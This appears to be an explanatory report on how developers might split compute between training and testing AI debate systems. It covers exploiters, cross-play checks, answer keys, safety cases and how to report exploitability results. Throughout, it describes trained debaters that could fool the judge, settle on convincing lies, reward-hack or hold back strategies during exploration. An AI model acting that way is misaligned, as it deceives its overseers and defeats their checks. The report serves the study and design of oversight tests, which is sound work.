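A developer can also run the strongest tests on a smaller training run. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. With an oversight game, the developer could train full-length exploiters against the players from a small run and use tests that need less compute on the large one. The results would apply to the large run only if larger players learned similar strategies, so the developer would still need to train an exploiter against the larger players, at least briefly.

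### Budget shares in practice

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, is the best-known case of using a lot of compute on exploiters. Its league of twelve learning agents had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine exploiters. Some exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and others in the whole league. Each agent trained on the same amount of hardware, so about three-quarters of the league's training compute went to exploiters.

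That share isn't directly comparable with a diagnostic budget, because AlphaStar's main agents trained against the exploiters and learned from losing to them. A developer could do the same in debate, and the compute would then be used for both finding weaknesses and fixing them. But those exploiters could no longer serve as an independent test. The developer would need new ones to test whether the players had become harder to exploit in general or had only learned to beat the exploiters in the league.

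Kirchner and colleagues' test of their verifiers is the closest precedent for oversight games in the research described so far. Its limit was six times the original training steps, which is similar to the 600% budget. The main papers on debate don't recommend a share. Kenton and colleagues don't say how much compute their cross-play took, and Buhl and colleagues name several tests of convergence without setting a budget for them.

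OpenAI estimates that its monitoring, a different safeguard from convergence testing, takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, though the share varies a lot between workloads. A large developer is therefore willing to use that much compute for safety, but this is not evidence that 20% is enough to test for convergence.

### Early checks, strong exploiters or correct answers

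A developer could spend most of the budget on frequent checks during training, because faults are cheaper to fix when found early. If Bob starts to exploit the judge at step 50 and the developer notices at step 60, stopping then saves $100 of the run's $250 cost. A check could match the newest Alice and Bob with opponents from 20 and 40 steps earlier. With 400 games in each of the four pairings, one check would cost about $4 and ten about $41. Kenton and colleagues point out that, without correct answers to compare against, a developer can't tell when reward hacking begins or which checkpoint is best. A test at the end of training may come long after the best checkpoint.

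With 400 games per pairing, these checks will often miss differences smaller than ten points. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level also have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the developer needs a stricter threshold or a second set of games before stopping a run.

A developer might spend the budget on exploiters at the end of training because people will use the final model, not an earlier checkpoint. Cross-play against old opponents tests only strategies that came up during the run, so a developer who relied on it alone for a program like KataGo would probably have had many reassuring results and no warning that the program could be exploited. However, finding an exploit after training leaves less time and money to fix it, and an exploiter that never learns anything uses up the budget without providing much evidence.

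A third option is to check the answers directly. The training is meant to produce correct answers, but it can converge to an equilibrium of convincing lies. If an answer key exists, generating 1,000 solutions with the small model would cost about $0.60 and measure accuracy to within about three percentage points. The developer can use the same key to check the judge.

But debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, and checking those by hand can be very slow. Buhl and colleagues expect the research tasks in their example to take a person 5 to 15 days each. Even if checking an answer took only a tenth of that time, 100 answers would take 50 to 150 working days. Buhl and colleagues also warn that human judgment may be accurate on mathematics problems with known answers and still fail on questions whose answers nobody can check. Accuracy measured today also doesn't show what Alice would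 do if she found a more rewarding way to mislead the judge.

On problems with an answer key, the developer should always use it, since it takes less compute than any of the other tests. The first 20% of the remaining budget is best used for early checks, because they can save training compute and the saved checkpoints are useful again at the end. Once those checks find nothing, more of them would add little, so the next part of the budget should go to an exploiter.

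### What safety arguments ask for

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model trained by debate. Their claim that training reached a global equilibrium has three parts: an equilibrium exists that players with realistic amounts of compute can play, training reached a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global.

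Only a proof can show that such an equilibrium exists, so testing won't help. Training curves and cross-play are evidence of a local equilibrium. Most of the diagnostic budget would go towards showing that the equilibrium is also global. Buhl and colleagues call their focus on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch" and say they have no good evidence against another possibility, that training gets stuck in a poor solution.

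One of their suggestions is to run best-of-n on a trusted model, meaning one the developer has reason to believe isn't holding back. If the trusted model's best attempts earn much more reward than the trained player does, the trained player may have avoided strategies it could have learned. A developer writing a safety case might therefore spend the $14 on samples from a trusted model instead of the final Bob, which could also be holding back.

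Other suggestions don't involve playing games. A second model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or researchers could look for signs of unexplored strategies in the trained model's weights. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods of looking inside models. If they are right, a developer could use six times as much compute on opponents as on training and still lack part of the evidence.

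Their sketch also requires training to continue after deployment. The model debates every answer it gives and learns from the results at regular intervals, so a test run before deployment soon goes out of date. Training a full-length exploiter after every update would take far too much compute, so there is a strong case for checks that use little compute and that the developer can repeat.

The sketch covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage, and this limits how much a test can be worth. If one bad decision can lose at most ρ and the model makes k decisions between updates, the total loss between updates is at most ρk. For example, if each decision can lose at most $100 and there are 500 decisions between updates, at most $50,000 is at risk. A test with a 10% chance of preventing that loss is worth up to $5,000. The limit applies only if the next update fixes the problem.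 If the exploit works by fooling the judge, further training may reinforce it, and the losses will continue.

Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet. They suggest combining such arguments with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour, so that the case doesn't depend on a single argument that might be flawed.

OpenAI has started to ask for safety arguments during training as well as before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because OpenAI doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

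According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning in general rather than oversight games specifically, and they don't cover deployment. The measures it lists include cleaning up training data, penalising models that exploit their test environments, storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and using checkpoints from a training run to attack the sandboxes that contain the model. None of these measures tests whether two players have reached an equilibrium.

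OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances. A developer using debate could schedule its tests in a similar way, running cross-play before continuing a long training run, a short exploiter before employees start using the model, and full-length exploiters before a wider release. The possible loss grows at each stage, so tests that use more compute become worthwhile under the decision rule.

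### What to report with an exploitability figure

Readers can't tell how much an exploitability figure means without knowing how the developer looked for opponents. A figure of 0.045 could come from a prompt that took five minutes to write or from months of training. The table gives an invented example from the $250 budget.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Opponent | New Bob, trained from the final Bob against a frozen Alice |
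| Compute | 60 steps, about $110 |
| Seeds | One |
| Questions | 1,600 new questions with one game on each, none used to train or choose the new Bob |
| Votes | One per game, from the judge used in training |
| Result | Alice's vote share fell from 50% to 41%, a gain of 9 points for Bob |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.5 to 12.5 points |
| Failed runs | One, which collapsed after 20 steps at a higher learning rate and cost about $37 |

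The measured lower bound on NashConv is 0.09, an average of 0.045 per player. The report should also say that nobody trained a new Alice, since the true figure could be much higher if Bob is the weaker player.

Random seeds and experimental settings need separate descriptions. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs that had different word limits and prompts, and they explain that the results varied about as much as those from different random seeds of the single-player baseline. Without that explanation, a reader might have mistaken the debate runs for four repeats of the same experiment.

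The number of votes matters when comparing two methods that use the judge differently. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two solutions shown together. They used seven votes instead of eight to match the total number of judgments in the comparison. A developer comparing exploiters should likewise say whether they had the same number of votes during training, because more votes give a clearer reward.

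Developers should also report how the software scored invalid outputs and give the number of invalid games next to the win rate. Otherwise, false perfect scores like those in Guan and Hou's control experiment could make a broken exploiter look strong or a frozen player look safe.

Failed runs are easy to leave out of a report, especially when a later run succeeds. If five exploiters fail and the sixth wins in new games, the exploit is real, but finding it took six runs' worth of compute. If all six fail, the developer should publish their learning curves so that readers can see whether the exploiters learned anything.
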